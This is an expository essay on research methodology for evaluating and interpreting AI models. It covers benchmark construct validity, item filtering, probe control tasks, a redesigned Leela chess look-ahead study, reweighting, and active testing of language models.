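Even a well-designed intervention can support the wrong conclusion if the items don't match the claim. Before choosing any items, researchers should write down their claim and the inputs it covers. The claim "Leela uses future moves in some tactical puzzles" requires very different items from "look-ahead decides a tenth of Leela's moves in rated games".

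Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. In 46.2%, the items were chosen at least partly by applying rules to a larger collection, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. Just 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

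These shares are approximate because when two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

The source of a test's problems can narrow what the test measures, even when nobody has filtered them by model performance. The review gives the example of the AIME, a competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend testing secondary skills such as arithmetic separately. For a question that combines two facts, this means first checking that the model knows each fact.

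### Choosing and checking the items

Researchers should report how many items each filter removes. Bean and colleagues do this for their review, which began with 46,114 articles and kept 2,189 after a keyword search, 522 after screening by a language model, and 445 after people read them. Jenner and colleagues don't give a count for each of their rules. The counts depend on the order of the filters, so it also helps to report how many items each filter would remove on its own.

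A random sample, which need not be large, should go through the same experiments as the filtered set. If a team studying chess puzzles tested 400 chosen at random from the 97.5% it had discarded, it could estimate the share of discarded puzzles that show an effect to within about 5 percentage points. This would narrow the range of possible shares for the whole collection from 97.5 points to about 10. A mechanism that appears in none of 1,000 random puzzles probably occurs in fewer than 0.3% of the collection.

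Choosing a filter's threshold on the same data used to measure the effect can overstate that effect. Suppose a team tries 20 thresholds that make no real difference, each on a separate batch of puzzles, and the average effect in each batch has a standard error of 0.1. The largest of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.19 above the true value. The team can remove this bias by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring the effect on another. Related items, such as puzzles from the same game or versions of the same word problem, should stay in the same part. But splitting the data doesn't make the filtered set more representative, because both parts pass through the same filter.

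Using several reference models shows whether a result depends on which one is chosen. The models should fail for different reasons. A chess team might use a small convolutional network, a small transformer, and a simple program that searches three moves deep but evaluates positions only by counting material. Puzzles that the program solves and both networks fail would be especially useful, since a little calculation is evidently enough to solve them. The team should report the results for each reference model separately instead of keeping only the puzzles that all three fail. That filter would leave a smaller, less typical set, and in most domains it would raise the share of mislabeled items.

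Someone should therefore check the official answers without knowing which items the models got wrong. Suppose reviewers check 200 failures and 200 successes in random order and find that the official answer is wrong for 30% of the failures and 2% of the successes. The team can then estimate how many failures are genuine and how much more common wrong official answers are among the failures. If reviewers check only the failures, they will miss items where the model matches a wrong official answer. If they see the model's answers, they may also be too ready to accept a plausible one.

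### Comparing probes with control tasks

Researchers can check a probe by using a network with random weights or a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. Nothing would have led the network to represent these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

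Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. With activations from ELMo, an early language model, a simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When they shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy barely changed.

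Selectivity can also show a difference between a trained and an untrained network that accuracy barely shows. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Probes on the untrained version seem to have relied more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels in control tasks make them unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored about 94% on the real task and 74% on the control. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The proposed explanation is that a network's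 activations can contain information that helps with the control task, such as which word is present, so success on the control doesn't come from the probe alone.

A control has to preserve the specific pattern that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the text, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe is scored by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain the differences.

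A similar control would work for the chess probe that predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy. Researchers could shuffle the correct squares among puzzles that have the same first-move square and the same type of piece on the third move, then train an identical probe. Its accuracy would show how well those two facts predict the third move's square. Another probe given only a list of ordinary chess features would test whether the information is specific to the future move.

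Agreement between methods is another useful check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different measures of one ability should agree (convergent validity) and that the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If patching, ablation and probing all detect look-ahead in Leela, they should give strong results on the same puzzles, and those results should be only weakly related to how easily random damage changes Leela's move. Otherwise the methods may agree because Leela's top move is only slightly favored in some puzzles, so almost any interference affects its choice.

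### A chess study with four groups of puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the small network fails and Leela solves. A redesigned study would draw puzzles at random from the full collection and sort them by whether each network ranks the correct first move highest. This would put every puzzle in one of four groups, whereas the original thresholds of 10% and 50% would leave many puzzles unclassified.

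The team would patch the third move's square in every group and measure how much the log odds of the correct first move change, with random squares as a baseline.

| Small network | Leela | What an effect would mean | What no effect could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | Solves | Leela uses the future move even where a simple heuristic is enough | A heuristic has already settled the choice |
| Fails | Solves | Leela uses the future move where the small network's heuristics fail | Leela has better heuristics or stores the information elsewhere |
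| Solves | Fails | Leela represents the right line, but something else outweighs it | Leela misses a move that the small network finds by heuristic or luck |
| Fails | Fails | Leela represents the right line but still prefers another move | Leela misses the line or follows a different one |

In every group, "uses the future move" could mean that the model looks ahead or that it relies on multi-move patterns. The design shows where information about the future move matters, but the team would still need a test like the changed rule to find out which of the two is responsible.

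The most useful comparison is between the puzzles both networks solve and those only Leela solves. Similar effects in the two groups would suggest that Leela uses future moves routinely. If the effect were strong only on puzzles the small network fails, future moves would matter mainly when simpler heuristics fail. The comparison should be between puzzles of the same type, since sacrifices are much more common among the small network's failures.

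The team can still measure an effect when Leela fails to choose the right move. Sandmann and colleagues point out that Leela often gives that move some probability, and that if this probability comes from look-ahead, disrupting look-ahead should reduce it. A fall from 20% to 5%, for example, is a drop of about 1.6 in log odds. The team should also patch the squares of the line Leela prefers, because Leela may be looking ahead along a wrong line.

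Signs of information flow alone would be harder to interpret. Cruz found that in some types of puzzle, head L12H12 carries information back along the winning line even when Leela doesn't choose it.

Requiring an altered board for each puzzle could filter the puzzles again. When the small network already finds the right move, it may often be impossible to lower Leela's probability for that move without affecting the small network too. When Leela already gives the right move a low probability, an altered board can't lower it much further. Sandmann and colleagues could use patching on only about 65% of their forgotten puzzles. The team should report how many puzzles in each group have a suitable altered board, and run an ablation that doesn't need one.

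With all four groups, the team can calculate an average for the whole collection. Suppose that both networks solve 70% of the puzzles, only Leela solves 20%, only the small network solves 2%, and both fail 8%. If the average effects are 0.3, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the overall average is about 0.66. Someone who studied only the puzzles that Leela alone solves would report 1.9. (All these figures are invented.)

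### Reweighting a filtered set

If a study has already discarded most of its items, reweighting can correct for a known change in the mix. In the original chess study, the first two moves share a target square in 83% of the filtered puzzles and 47% of the original collection. Suppose that the average effect is 2.0 when they share a square and 1.0 when they don't. Both effects are hypothetical. The averages are then

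filtered mix: 0.83 × 2.0 + 0.17 × 1.0 = 1.83

original mix: 0.47 × 2.0 + 0.53 × 1.0 = 1.47

This is the same as weighting each puzzle by its group's original share divided by its filtered share. Puzzles with a shared square get a weight of 0.47/0.83, or 0.57, and the others get 0.53/0.17, or 3.1. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If effects vary equally within both groups, the 22,500 weighted puzzles give about the same precision as 11,700 unweighted ones.

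The correction assumes that the kept puzzles in each group resemble the discarded ones, apart from chance. But a puzzle was kept only if the small network failed it, whether or not its moves share a square. Only about 4.4% of puzzles with a shared square and 0.8% of the others passed the filters, so the discarded puzzles largely determine the average for the collection. If their average effect were only 0.5 with a shared square and 0.25 without, the true average for the collection would be about 0.40, far below the reweighted 1.47.

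Adding more features to the weights helps only while each combination of features still has enough puzzles. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the line ends in checkmate, would divide the puzzles into 1,024 groups with an average of 22 puzzles each, and many groups would be empty. More importantly, weighting can't recover a type of puzzle that the filter removed entirely, because the weight would require dividing by that type's share of the filtered set, which is zero. The original study's data therefore can't show what happens in the puzzles that the small network found easy.

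### Active testing

Researchers can avoid empty groups by making some items less likely to be chosen instead of excluding them. Active testing uses this idea to estimate a model's average performance when labels are expensive. It samples more heavily from items where the model is likely to do badly, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a model fails 60% of 100 hard questions and 2% of 900 easy ones, for an overall failure rate of 7.8%. If researchers draw half of their sample from each group, the unweighted average would be 31%. To correct this, they can weight each question by its group's share of the collection divided by its group's share of the sample, which is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for hard questions and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for easy ones. The weighted average is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 2% = 7.8%. With 100 draws, its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with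 2.7 for a simple random sample.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator that also allows for drawing each item only once. If the collection has N items and the researchers will label M of them, the item they draw at step m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which they chose it at that step. The estimate is the average of each item's loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives the official answer less probability) multiplied by its weight. If all the remaining items are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

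To set the probabilities, the team used a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the target model's loss would be high. The surrogate learned only from a few labelled examples in its prompt, usually 50, and could be much smaller than the target. The team also raised any probability below a tenth of what random sampling would give, so every item kept some chance of selection. A chess team could do something similar by keeping every puzzle the small network fails and a random one in 50 of those it solves, then giving each solved puzzle it keeps a weight of 50.

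Across four text-classification datasets, active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. On MMLU, which is harder, the advantage was less reliable. With Llama-2 7B as the surrogate, active testing was often no better than random sampling, because the surrogate lacked the knowledge to predict where the target would fail. Gemma-3 4B usually worked better, although it is smaller and comes from a different family than the Llama targets.

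The method failed on a set of movie-review sentences when Llama-2 70B served as both target and surrogate. After 400 labels, its squared error was more than three times that of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. The target gave the official label a probability below 5% (a loss above 3) on 136 sentences, and 67% of these were mislabelled.

The likely reason is that both copies of the model were confident of the correct label, so the method predicted a low loss and seldom chose these sentences. When it did choose one, both the loss and the weight were large, so a single sentence could shift the whole estimate. The smaller 7B surrogate worked well on the same data, perhaps because it was less confident of those labels, which led the method to choose the sentences more often.

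Removing all 136 sentences solved the problem, but it also filtered the test items based on the target model's failures. About 45 of the sentences apparently had correct labels, so removing them hides some of the model's real mistakes. A blind check of the labels would be safer.
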